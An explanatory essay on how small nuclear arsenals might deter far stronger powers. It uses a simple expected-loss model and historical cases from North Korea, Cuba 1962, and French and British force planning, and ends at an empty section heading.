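# Small nuclear arsenals as protection for weak states against far stronger powers

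## What a small nuclear arsenal is supposed to do for a weak state

Some states that could not hope to win a war against a far stronger power rely on a small nuclear arsenal to keep that power from attacking or coercing them. Such an arsenal is far smaller than the opponent's, anywhere from a handful of warheads to a few hundred. North Korea is the clearest current example. It has about 60 warheads and an economy roughly a nine-hundredth the size of the American one, and the United States has failed to make it disarm. In August 2026 a State Department spokesperson said that the United States "remains committed to the complete denuclearization of North Korea" (The Korea Times, *State Dept. reaffirms US commitment to 'complete' denuclearization of N. Korea*, 2026). Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, told his parliament the same year that its nuclear status was "absolutely irreversible", the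 German broadcaster DW reported. In late November Kim added that it was enough to be able to contain the enemies' nuclear threats and "to retaliate in a worst-case scenario" (Feng, *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure*, 2026).

This has at least two possible explanations. The 60 warheads may cancel out most of what American superiority could otherwise achieve, or the United States may never have wanted North Korean disarmament badly enough to fight for it, in which case the warheads may deter less than they seem to. Choosing between these explanations requires some defined terms, some numbers and a rough model of what makes a stronger state hold back.

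### The basic terms

Deterrence means persuading another state not to act by making it fear the consequences. Compellence means using threats to make another state do something, or stop or undo something it is already doing. Coercion covers both. Washington is attempting compellence when it demands that Pyongyang give up its bombs, and Pyongyang is practising deterrence when it keeps them to discourage an invasion. Strategists generally consider compellence harder, and strong states also fail to compel weak ones that have no nuclear weapons. The American failure to make North Korea disarm is therefore weaker evidence for the power of Kim's arsenal than it looks.

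A first strike is an attack on an opponent that has not yet used its nuclear weapons. It is a disarming strike if it aims to destroy those weapons before the opponent can launch them. A second strike is retaliation for a first strike, and a state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after being hit. Strategists also distinguish counterforce targeting, which is aimed at the opponent's military forces, including its nuclear weapons, from countervalue targeting, which is aimed at its cities and economy. A state with 60 warheads cannot destroy thousands of American ones, so its threat rests largely on what it could do to cities, bases and ports. To deter an invasion, it needs the invader to expect that the damage would outweigh the gains from winning, but it does not need to be able to stop the invading army.

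The lower limit on an arsenal's size is usually called minimum (or minimal) deterrence, which Erästö (2022), in *Revisiting 'Minimal Nuclear Deterrence'*, describes as the smallest arsenal that a state perceives as sufficient to deter. Proposals for cutting the American arsenal to that level have ranged from 311 to 1,000 warheads. One analyst set the limit by explosive power instead, at 512 kilotons for the whole force. Erästö notes that the smallest credible number in theory is two, one warhead that the enemy might destroy in a first strike and another that it knows would survive. In practice, nobody treats two as enough. A small force is an easier target than a large one, and a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to fire them early in a crisis.

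Advocates of minimum deterrence answer that an arsenal's survival depends more on how a state hides and protects its weapons than on how many it has. Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find, and deep, reinforced shelters are hard to destroy. Some advocates also argue that retaliation need not be certain. They think an attacker's doubt that it could destroy every weapon, known as "first-strike uncertainty", is enough to deter an attack.

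Minimum deterrence fits weak states imperfectly. In its narrow form, it reserves nuclear weapons for answering a nuclear attack, and most of its advocates think it compatible with a promise never to use them first. But a weak state that fears a conventional invasion needs the invader to believe that it might use nuclear weapons first. Erästö notes that analysts disagree over whether minimum deterrence permits this threat. Pakistan and North Korea keep nuclear weapons almost entirely to make it.

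### Who has how many, and how large the gaps are

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The figures below are estimates for the start of 2026 from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date. The military stockpile figure matters most here because it excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
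|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

These numbers are not equally reliable. The American one builds on an official declaration of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. Pakistan publishes no figures, and Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons. For North Korea, Kristensen and colleagues start from the fissile material it has probably produced, enough for at least 90 warheads, and assume that it has assembled only some of them. A zero in the "Deployed" column means that the warheads are probably stored apart from their missiles, though a state may be able to bring them together in a crisis. India's zero may already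 be out of date. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) think the country may have begun sending a few warheads to sea on a single submarine.

The gap between the United States and North Korea is even wider in economic size than in warheads. The International Monetary Fund put American GDP in 2025 at $30.8 trillion, according to The Tribune's *India drops to 6th position in global GDP rankings list*. South Korea's central bank estimated the North's national income for the same year at $33.79 billion, The Korea Times (2026) reported. National income differs slightly from GDP, but the difference hardly matters when the ratio is about 900 to 1.

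North Korean military spending is much harder to estimate, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) leaves the country out of its totals. The US State Department estimated North Korea's 2019 spending at $4.31 billion to $11 billion, or 14.9 to 26.4 per cent of GDP, according to Asia Business Daily. Grevatt and MacDonald (2024), writing for the defence publisher Janes, gave a far lower figure of about $1.47 billion for 2023. The United States spent $954 billion in 2025. That is roughly 90 to 650 times North Korea's military spending, depending on the estimate, and about 28 times its entire national income.

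India and Pakistan are a different kind of pair because they have almost the same number of warheads, and Pakistan's weakness lies in money and conventional forces. India's GDP in 2025 was $3.92 trillion, between nine and ten times Pakistan's, which Global Finance puts at $410.5 billion. SIPRI puts India's military spending at $92.1 billion and Pakistan's at $11.9 billion, a ratio of nearly eight to one. Pakistan's arsenal is still small by world standards. The pair is a useful case for studying what nuclear weapons do against a stronger conventional army, but a poor one for studying whether a few dozen warheads can deter a state with several thousand.

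### A simple model of when the stronger state holds back

Most arguments about small arsenals turn on four quantities. Let *s* be the chance that warheads survive whatever the stronger state does to them and then reach their targets. Let *r* be the chance that the weaker side launches if it still can. *L* is the loss that the stronger state would suffer from what lands, and *G* is what it stands to gain by attacking or by pressing its demand. The threat of retaliation deters the stronger state when

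*s × r × L > G*

The left side is the expected loss, meaning the damage multiplied by the chance of suffering it. All four quantities are the stronger state's leaders' own estimates, since they act on what they believe. *G* is a net figure that already accounts for the ordinary costs of a war and the chance that the attack fails. A good conventional army or a powerful ally therefore lowers *G* regardless of how many warheads the weak state has.

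The easiest mistake in estimating *s* is to assume that each warhead's chance of getting through is independent of the others'. If each of 60 warheads had an independent 5 per cent chance of surviving and arriving, the chance that at least one would get through would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance each, it would still be about 45 per cent. These high figures depend almost entirely on independence. But warheads share storage sites, crews and radio links, and an attacker who has found one launcher may have found the others by the same method. If all 60 warheads either got through or failed together, a 5 per cent chance for each would mean a 5 per cent chance for the whole force. This calculation supports the claim that how a state keeps its weapons matters more than how many it has.

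The launch probability *r* is harder to estimate, because it depends on a decision that would probably be ruinous for whoever made it. A weak state that fires a nuclear weapon at a much stronger nuclear power can expect devastating retaliation, so its leaders have good reason to accept a minor humiliation instead. If they are told to give up power, and perhaps their lives, they have much less to lose by launching. So *r* rises with the size of the demand. A state's nuclear threshold is the point in a conflict at which it would use nuclear weapons. Since the other side can only guess where that point lies, *r* rises gradually as the pressure grows.

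To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the warheads that land would cause a loss of 1,000 units and *s* is 0.3. Overthrowing the weaker government is worth 200 units to the stronger state, which believes there is a 90 per cent chance that a government about to fall would launch. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.9 × 1,000, or 270 units, so the stronger state holds back. A single air raid is worth only 10 units, but the stronger state puts the chance of a nuclear reply at half a per cent. The expected loss is then 1.5 units, and the raid goes ahead. The result can differ, since a large enough *G* can outweigh a rise in *r*, but the model gives no reason to expect weapons that prevent an invasion to prevent every milder attack as well.

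The inequality is a simplification, and crude in places. Nobody has a common unit for a lost city and a disarmed rival, so it can help locate a disagreement but can't settle it by calculation. It treats a government as a single mind weighing consequences, and it leaves out accidents. It also assumes that the stronger state loses nothing by holding back, which is wrong if that state expects the weaker one to attack eventually anyway. The terms also affect each other. An attempted disarming strike lowers *s*, but a government that sees one coming may be more willing to fire whatever it has left. In a conventional invasion that leaves the missiles alone, *s* stays high, and deterrence depends mainly on whether the defender would dare to use nuclear weapons first.

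Strategists have long disagreed about how strong the threat of retaliation must be. Believers in existential deterrence think the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation is enough, while believers in assured destruction want a near-certain ability to destroy a set share of the opponent's society.

### Three kinds of pressure

People who disagree about whether small arsenals work are often talking about different kinds of pressure. Some point out that nobody has invaded North Korea, while others point to air strikes on Pakistan or to decades of sanctions. These facts are all correct and do not conflict, because a weak state might hope to prevent at least three kinds of pressure, and the value of *r* is very different for each.

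The most serious threat is invasion, or any other attempt to overthrow the government. This is where *r* is highest and the case for a small arsenal is strongest. But the evidence is hard to interpret because it consists of wars that did not happen, and a stronger state may have had other reasons not to attack.

Limited attacks include air raids, missile strikes, commando operations and seizures of small pieces of territory, where the attacker intends to stop well short of threatening the government's survival. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases with conventional weapons, including some bases that Kristensen and Korda report as having nuclear missions. Pakistan's roughly 170 warheads did not prevent the strikes. However, both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional, and the arsenals may well have helped limit what India chose to do. Whether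 deterrence failed depends on whether Pakistan's weapons were meant to prevent limited attacks or only larger ones.

A weak state may also face economic and diplomatic pressure, meaning sanctions, isolation and the refusal of recognition. A nuclear threat against a trade embargo is barely believable, and *r* is close to zero. North Korea's arsenal has attracted such pressure. When the US Treasury announced a recent round of sanctions, it said that North Korean hackers had stolen more than $3 billion in three years and that they launder money to pay for the nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Appears to Reject Trump's Offer for Talks*. A North Korean official, Kim Un Chol, replied that sanctions would not change his country's thinking. He may be right, but if so, the government's tolerance for hardship and its trade with China and Russia explain this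 at least as much as its missiles do.

Recognition as a nuclear state is a similar case. Kim Jong Un says that his country will never seek anyone's approval. Yet Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi Said Committed to North Korea Denuclearization* that earlier in 2026 Kim said it could "get along well" with the United States if Washington acknowledged its nuclear status. Feng expects him to make acceptance of his weapons a condition of any new summit, and then to demand the lifting of UN sanctions. These are aims of compellence because they require the United States to act, and so far his warheads have not achieved them.

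## How much damage must a stronger state fear?

*L*, the loss that the stronger state fears, is the only one of the model's four quantities that a government once tried to calculate. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wanted to work out how many nuclear weapons the United States needed to deter the Soviet Union. He set a level of damage that American forces should be able to inflict even after a Soviet first strike, and called it assured destruction. A state with 60 warheads will struggle to deter a continental power if deterrence requires damage on that scale, but it may have more than it needs if the likely loss of a city or two is enough.

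### McNamara's percentages

McNamara first asked for the ability to kill 25 to 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy two-thirds of Soviet industry, according to Michael Krepon's *Assured Destruction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). He later lowered this to 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. Payne's *Minimum Deterrence* (2013) reports that McNamara publicly argued that 400 "equivalent megatons" would be enough. (The unit adjusts for the fact that one very large bomb destroys less than several smaller ones with the same total yield.) His staff wanted that much on each of the three parts of the American force (bombers, land-based missiles and submarines), according to *In the Shadow of MAD* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

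The requirement stopped in the hundreds because extra warheads add less and less damage. According to Pentagon calculations summarised in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the doctrine, 100 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. With 200, the shares rose only to 21 and 72 per cent. The second hundred would have killed about 15 million more people, less than half as many as the first. An attacker hits the biggest cities first, so each further warhead falls on a smaller one. Cities and factories also stay where they are, as Leitenberg (2026) points out, so the list of targets remains roughly constant. The number of warheads needed to target the enemy's weapons has no such limit, because the enemy can keep building more.

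McNamara could tell from these numbers where more warheads would add little damage, but not how much damage Soviet leaders feared. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked on the figures at the Pentagon, later called the standard a "judgment" that the president and Congress had accepted. The standard was also useful in budget fights. The Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara chose 1,000, a number he thought Congress would find acceptably large. William Kaufmann, one of his advisers, said in 1996 that assured destruction was mainly "a device to try to fend off the Air Force".

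The percentages are therefore poor evidence of the least damage needed to deter. The Pentagon estimated that 100 delivered megatons would meet the industrial part of the later standard and 200 would meet the population part, so 400 left a wide margin. The actual force was far larger. In a September 1967 speech quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara said that the forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons.

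### One bomb on one city

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought that far less damage would deter real political leaders. In "To Cap the Volcano", a 1969 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that they would recognise in advance that losing one city to one hydrogen bomb was a catastrophic blunder, and that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". Writers on both sides of the argument still quote the passage, including Forsyth (2016) in *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals*. Bundy still held this view in 1978, when he said that the United States needed much less than parity or assured-destruction levels of weaponry, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons*.

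McGeorge Bundy coined the term "existential deterrence" in "The Bishops and the Bomb", an essay on the American Catholic bishops' letter about nuclear war that appeared in The New York Review of Books in June 1983. He argued that deterrence comes from the existence of the weapons and from uncertainty about what would happen once a nuclear war began, and that declared doctrines and targeting plans add little to it. But Bundy assumed that each side would still have usable weapons after the other's worst attack, so his argument doesn't cover a state whose few bombs are all stored in one known bunker.

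Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, applied similar reasoning to weak states. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he called American estimates of what deterrence requires "absurdly high". He observed that populations and industries cluster in a few places. The ten largest Soviet cities held a quarter of the country's industrial capacity and a quarter of its urban population, and more than a quarter of Egyptians lived in four cities. A handful of warheads could therefore do great damage even to a superpower and come close to destroying a small country.

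Waltz also thought that nuclear weapons change how leaders reason about risk. A government can sensibly start a conventional war that it will probably win, because it expects to survive a defeat, but it would need to be nearly certain of success to attack a nuclear opponent. It is also less likely to miscalculate, because it does not need a close estimate of the opponent's nuclear forces to know that the damage could be terrible. Waltz argued that leaders who are wondering whether they would lose two cities or ten have already stopped looking for a favourable gamble. He conceded that a deterrent force needs some minimum capability, but thought nobody could specify it precisely.

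According to Forsyth, a single 300-kiloton warhead exploding above Trafalgar Square on a working day would kill about 240,000 people at once. Above Mumbai it would kill more than a million. These figures are far below McNamara's percentages, but a government would have to want something very badly to accept such losses.

### The arithmetic of a small risk

The disagreement between McNamara's standard and Bundy's is easier to see with the model. Write *p* for *s × r*, the overall chance of retaliation, and the stronger state holds back when

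*p > G / L*

The chance needed to deter falls quickly as the loss grows:

| Loss as a multiple of the gain | Chance of retaliation above which the stronger state holds back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

If the loss is 100 times the gain, the break-even point is a 1 per cent chance of suffering the loss. A force with a one-in-ten chance of getting through, held by a government with a one-in-ten chance of using it, poses exactly that risk. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, made the same point in 1954, writing that to deter aggression "the probable hurt" need only outbalance "the probable gain". Waltz quoted Dulles in a 1990 article, "Nuclear Myths and Political Realities", which Forsyth draws on.

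The formula also gives a rough value for extra warheads. If the stronger state measures its loss in deaths alone, then on the Pentagon's figures, going from 100 delivered megatons to 200 raises *L* by 40 per cent, which lowers the necessary *p* by a little under 30 per cent. A weak state could gain more by doubling the chance that its existing warheads survive, which would halve the launch probability it needs.

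But by the same arithmetic, a small arsenal can fail to deter. If the stronger state's leaders believe that they can destroy or intercept everything with 99.9 per cent confidence, even a loss 500 times the gain will not stop them. Moreover, *p* should count only the risk that attacking adds. Suppose they think that leaving a hostile neighbour's weapons alone carries a 3 per cent chance of an eventual nuclear attack, while a disarming strike carries a 2 per cent chance of retaliation with the same weapons. Striking then looks safer, and a larger *L* does not change this, because the loss is equally large either way. This is the reasoning behind preventive war. Waltz's answer depends on some weapons surviving, since an attacker can rarely be sure of finding them all.

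It is also doubtful that leaders multiply in this way. They may treat a 1 per cent risk as zero, or refuse to take it.

### Cuba, 1962

Supporters of small arsenals most often cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed missile sites that Soviet troops were building in Cuba. President Kennedy considered an air strike and an invasion but chose a naval blockade. After thirteen days Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

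Henry Kissinger, later secretary of state, recalled that in 1962 the Soviet Union had only "60–70 truly strategic warheads", while the United States had about 2,000 in missiles and bombs. The ratio was roughly 30 to 1, although counts vary with the bombers and missiles they include. Kissinger thought that if some of the Soviet weapons had survived an American attack, they could have done "horrendous damage". A strike that destroyed nine-tenths of them would have left six or seven, more than enough for what Bundy called a catastrophic blunder.

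According to Waltz, the Air Force's Tactical Air Command promised Kennedy that an air strike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee all of them. These missiles were on a nearby island under constant American surveillance. A first strike on the Soviet Union would have been much harder, because American forces would have had to find weapons across a continent.

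Pentagon officials had also been estimating how many people a wider war would kill. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962), a table dated that February, projected that a Soviet first strike on military and urban targets would kill 75 million Americans and 115 million West Europeans. The table assumed the forces expected in 1966, so it overstates the damage the Soviet Union could have done in 1962, especially after an American first strike, but American officials were thinking about losses of this scale.

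Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that if he bombed the missile sites, the Soviets would probably seize West Berlin, leaving him only one alternative, "which is to fire nuclear weapons". He also worried that the allies would blame trigger-happy Americans for losing the city. His reasoning was therefore less direct than "some of their missiles might get through". He feared that Soviet conventional strength in Europe would lead him to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet warheads made the possible outcome terrible, but without Berlin the danger would have seemed more remote. A weak state with 60 warheads and no hostage comparable to Berlin could not count on the same caution.

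Kennedy still ran a considerable risk. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, he later said that the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed "between one out of three and even". War might not have meant bombs on American cities, but a president who followed the 1 per cent rule would be unlikely to have ordered a blockade at those odds. Perhaps Kennedy thought that letting the missiles stay was nearly as dangerous. The blockade offered much of the gain of an air strike at a lower risk, so bombing would have added little. Fear of retaliation will restrain a strong state more easily when that state has another option to try first.

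It did not stop the United States from getting its main demand. Payne cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that strategic inferiority seems to have had "a profound effect" on Soviet behaviour in the crisis, and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig has made a statistical case that nuclear superiority wins such confrontations. The two readings of Cuba are compatible, because the smaller arsenal helped to deter an attack but the Soviet Union still gave way. However, Khrushchev agreed only to remove missiles from another country, which is weak evidence of how the Soviet Union would have answered a demand to give up its own arsenal.

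### Leaders who accept the loss

The fullest critique of this way of thinking is a 2013 study directed by Keith Payne at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research institute. It criticised minimum deterrence as a policy for the United States itself. Payne accepts that nuclear weapons deter but argues that no one can know in advance how few are enough. He argues that a small force works reliably only if the opponent understands the threat, believes it, cares about the targets, finds backing down tolerable and keeps control of its own forces, among other conditions. In his view, leaders differ too much for anyone to guarantee that all these conditions will hold.

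The risk of nuclear attack has not always deterred leaders. Korechika Anami, Japan's war minister, wanted to fight on after Hiroshima even if Japan was destroyed. Mao Zedong supposedly wrote to Khrushchev in 1958 that China would accept a first strike for the sake of final victory. In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba while expecting that this "may end in a big war", and Cuba's leaders urged him to attack the United States although they expected their own country to perish. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 despite its presumed nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982.

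These cases are weaker evidence against Bundy and Waltz than they first appear. Anami lost the argument, and Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima. The Cubans did not control the missiles, and Khrushchev, who did, backed down. Payne takes Mao's letter from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday whose use of sources many historians of China have criticised, and Mao did not start a nuclear war. Egypt, Syria and Argentina did attack, but Egypt and Syria were fighting mainly for land Israel had occupied in 1967, and Argentina took a remote colony. Their leaders could reasonably doubt that anyone would use nuclear weapons over such places. In the model's terms, *r* was low, so the attacks are little evidence of how these leaders would have weighed the loss of a capital city.

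Payne's point about values is harder to answer. *L* is whatever the other side's leaders mind losing, and a dictator may care more about his own survival and his security forces than about the population. Payne concludes that the United States needs a large and varied arsenal to threaten what such leaders value, including their deep bunkers, but a weak state cannot afford one. If the stronger state's ruler doesn't care about his cities, most of what a small arsenal can threaten has no value to him.

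Waltz replied that rulers want a country they can go on ruling. He pointed out that Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, both often cited as irrational, became cautious when foreign retaliation endangered their hold on power. Even Hitler, he argued, calculated realistically between 1936 and 1939 and would probably have been deterred by a threat of mass death in Germany; if not, his generals might have disobeyed him. That last claim is speculative, and the hope that generals will mutiny is a weak basis for a security policy. Forsyth, who wrote about the same general objection without addressing Payne's study, says that irrational leaders are much harder to find in the real world than in theory, and that most leaders are "merely reasonable" people who grow careful when they face a nuclear opponent.

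The objection is also weaker when the state being deterred has an elected government, as the United States and India do, because its leaders answer to voters in the cities at risk. It is stronger for Russia or China, where a ruler could more easily stay in power after a loss that the country would regard as unbearable.

### What a lucky record can prove

People have doubted small retaliatory forces for as long as such forces have existed. An early paper, RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, argued that even large numbers of hardened missiles would not by themselves guarantee enough retaliation to deter a deliberate Soviet attack in the 1960s. No attack came, but that is weak evidence against the argument, because it is hard to prove that deterrence prevented a war. The lecture notes in NuclearPolicy101's *Deterrence* (2025) compare attempting such a proof to dividing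 by zero, because one can get nearly any answer one likes.

Luck makes the record even harder to interpret. If every serious nuclear crisis carried an independent 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, ten crises would still all end peacefully about 35 per cent of the time. A few peaceful outcomes are therefore not enough to tell whether the system is very safe or rather dangerous. Forsyth infers that China's few hundred warheads dissuade the United States and Russia, since neither has used force to stop China's military build-up. This inference has a similar weakness, because both might have held back even if China had had no warheads.

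Payne's best evidence of successful deterrence is awkward for his case. He cites a study of Soviet records which found that American nuclear capabilities were the most important restraint on Stalin during the Berlin crisis of 1948 and 1949. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, each far weaker than the hydrogen bombs Bundy had in mind. Stalin could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so an American threat was easier to believe than a weak state's threat against a superpower would be. Yet if the study is right, a few dozen bombs could do enough damage to worry even a ruler who had shown little concern for his people's lives.

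Payne also observes that if a few weapons are enough to deter, North Korea must be able to deter the United States. He means this as a warning, since other hostile states would then have a stronger reason to build bombs, but it is not a reason to think the claim false. His recommendations include missile defences against new nuclear powers with modest arsenals. Such defences would reduce the chance that any warhead arrives, but not the damage from each one that lands.

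## How France and Britain sized their forces against the Soviet Union

As medium-sized powers, France and Britain had to decide how many Soviet cities they needed to threaten. Both were within easy range of Soviet missiles and had far less money for warheads than the Soviet Union or the United States. French leaders based their answer on what France would be worth to a conqueror. British officials drew up lists of cities and tended to revise them when the available weapons changed.

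### What is France worth?

France exploded its first atomic bomb in 1960. By then its leaders had lost much of their faith in American protection. The United States had refused to back the French and British attack on Egypt in 1956, and a year later the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach American cities. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, did not blame the United States for putting its own survival first, but he concluded that France needed its own nuclear force.

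The best-known theory behind this policy came from Pierre Gallois, an air force colonel who had discussed nuclear strategy with de Gaulle in April 1956. His doctrine of proportional deterrence held that a weak state can deter a strong one if the damage it can inflict would outweigh what the strong state would gain by conquering it (Hyland, *French Nuclear Forces*, 1985). By this reasoning, France did not need to match Soviet forces. Gallois argued that even on pessimistic assumptions French bombers could destroy ten Russian cities, and that "France is not a prize worthy of ten Russian cities".

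In the model's terms, Gallois based *L* on *G*. But damage slightly greater than the prize deters only if retaliation is certain, and any doubt raises the damage required. French officials also moved toward requiring greater damage, though not through a formal model. By 1964 de Gaulle was speaking of risks "incommensurable" with the benefit of conquering France, and the government's 1972 White Paper on defence required a risk out of proportion to the stake.

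Nobody could say what France was worth to the Soviet Union, so planners used a rough substitute. In January 1963 de Gaulle told his ministers that the force would make it possible "to kill as many Russians as there are French", which meant about 48 million people. This was an odd measure, since the size of the French population is a poor guide to the losses Soviet leaders would have accepted to control France, but it gave the planners a number. De Gaulle had also instructed them in 1961 to aim at destroying about half of the Soviet economy.

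In 1966 France had 36 Mirage IV bombers, each with one 60-kiloton bomb, or about two megatons in all. In 1970 Lucien Poirier, a strategist who had worked in the defence ministry, estimated that the force could kill 14 to 18 million people, with a 50 per cent chance of success. France could not threaten to kill roughly as many people as lived in France until around 1980, when it had 82 one-megaton warheads on submarines and land-based missiles. Even that count includes the missiles on submarines in port. Either de Gaulle's targets were higher than deterrence required, or something besides French weapons was restraining the Soviet Union.

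### Cities, then the state, with one warning first

Cities suited a small force because they are large enough to hit without very accurate missiles. French governments decided against attacking Soviet nuclear weapons. General Guy Méry, chief of the armed forces staff in the late 1970s, called a limited first strike on them "totally stupid" because France would destroy only a small part of the Soviet force and then suffer immediate retaliation.

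Around 1980 France shifted its emphasis from killing people to wrecking the Soviet economy and government. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, president from 1974 to 1981, wrote in his memoirs that he had set the goal of destroying 40 per cent of Soviet economic capacity west of the Urals and disorganising the country's leadership. French officials worried that Soviet civil defence might protect much of the population, and a parliamentary report in 1980 expressed doubt that threats to the population would necessarily deter Soviet leaders. Giscard also gave ethical reasons for the change. The practical difference was smaller than it sounds, since one official account of the new approach described 100 to 150 large cities destroyed and tens of millions of people dead.

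Because France targeted cities, a president who saw Soviet troops advancing through West Germany could either let them come or start an exchange that would probably destroy France. The French army received short-range Pluton missiles in 1974, and for several years French leaders disagreed about whether these were for fighting battles or for warning the attacker. They eventually decided that France would give a warning by making one limited nuclear strike on military targets. The strike would show the attacker that it had reached France's vital interests and that strikes on the attacker's homeland would come next. François Mitterrand, Giscard's successor, called this a "final and unique warning".

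The warning strike had to be a single one because France would lose a series of limited exchanges with an opponent that had many more weapons. It was meant to make the larger threat easier to believe, and so raise *r*, and to give the attacker one more chance to stop. But the attacker might answer with a nuclear strike. The Pluton also had a range of only 120 kilometres, so missiles fired from eastern France would have landed in West Germany, the ally France was supposed to help protect.

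### Britain's city lists

British officials first tried to calculate how much damage they needed to be able to inflict. *Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie, 2013), written by a disarmament campaigner from declassified files, describes how a research group called JIGSAW looked for the point at which a country would stop functioning. The group thought this "breakdown" would occur when an attack affected half of the population, or three-quarters of the people in cities. Its estimates of the warheads needed against the Soviet Union ranged from about 100 to 17,670. After that, officials and ministers mostly chose numbers by judgement and bargaining.

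| Date | Who proposed the standard | Damage thought sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Officials studying the deterrent | 40 cities, with 38 million dead |
| By 1962 | Ministers | 15 cities |
| 1962 | Joint Intelligence Committee | 20 cities, or perhaps the 5 largest, including Moscow |
| 1972 | Joint Intelligence Committee | Moscow |
| 1978 | Duff–Mason report | Command bunkers in and around Moscow; or Moscow, Leningrad and 2 other cities; or 10 cities without Moscow; or 30 single-warhead targets without Moscow |
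| 1978 | David Owen, foreign secretary | 1 million dead |

The five-city standard of 1962 became known as the Moscow criterion. The intelligence committee argued that losing those cities would put the Soviet Union at an unacceptable disadvantage against the United States. The standard was also convenient, because Britain was about to buy American Polaris missiles and could count on keeping only one submarine at sea. Planners in 1965 expected 13 of its 16 missiles to reach their targets, enough for Moscow, Leningrad and five or six other cities. The twenty-city standard needed two submarines on patrol, and the head of the Navy used it in 1964 to argue unsuccessfully for a fifth submarine.

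Soviet missile defences then made it doubtful that Britain could strike Moscow. A 1972 treaty allowed the Soviet Union 100 interceptors, which the United States could easily overwhelm but a single British submarine might not. In 1973 a British assessment put the chance of getting 12 warheads through at 45 to 88 per cent. Britain could have aimed at undefended cities instead, but a 1972 Ministry of Defence study had concluded that the defences showed what Soviet leaders valued most, so a force able to penetrate them could by definition do unacceptable damage. The Moscow criterion now meant the ability to get through the city's defences. The inference about Soviet values is reasonable, but using it as a rule for buying weapons lets the opponent raise the cost by improving its defences.

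Britain's Chevaline programme fitted Polaris missiles with decoys to confuse the interceptors defending Moscow. Each missile carried two warheads instead of three to make room for the decoys. Chevaline cost far more than planned and entered service only in 1982. From 1976, the war plan for a single submarine targeted five or ten undefended cities. Michael Quinlan, a senior defence official who shaped much of British nuclear policy, accepted this as a stopgap but argued that cancelling Chevaline would mean openly giving up the ability to hit Moscow.

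Some people in the British government thought much less would do. In 1971 Hermann Bondi, the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser, suggested that the loss of Riga or Odessa might be enough to protect Britain itself, though protecting West Germany would take more. One official asked whether anyone would want to explain to the French that Britain had built a force with a 50 per cent chance of destroying Riga. This objection was about prestige, and it does not show that Soviet leaders would have accepted losing Riga.

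The Duff–Mason report raised the same problem in 1978. Sir Antony Duff, a diplomat, led the work on what damage would deter the Soviet Union, and Ronald Mason, Bondi's successor, led the work on weapons. Duff's group ranked its options by how surely they would deter but thought any of them would be adequate, including the two that did not involve striking Moscow. Senior officials saw that this weakened the case for Chevaline. According to Ainslie, they persuaded the prime minister, James Callaghan, to keep the findings from Owen and from Denis Healey, the chancellor, for six months.

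Owen doubted that Soviet leaders would risk even one major city "for the limited prize of an attack on Britain alone", which is close to Gallois's argument. Quinlan replied that a million deaths was a modest figure for a country that had lost 20 million civilians in the Second World War. This reply is weak because the Soviet Union suffered those deaths after Germany invaded it, and its leaders might have been all the more reluctant to risk such losses for a conquest they did not need.

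Callaghan and his colleagues found all of Duff's options "unnecessarily exacting". Margaret Thatcher's government chose the American Trident missile in December 1979, apparently without agreeing on a damage standard. The Navy had already picked Trident in 1977, before Duff's study began. Quinlan later wrote that the usual method had been assessing what an existing or planned force could do "and then considering whether that sufficed". The British numbers are therefore about as poor a guide to what Soviet leaders feared as McNamara's were.

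### A second centre of decision

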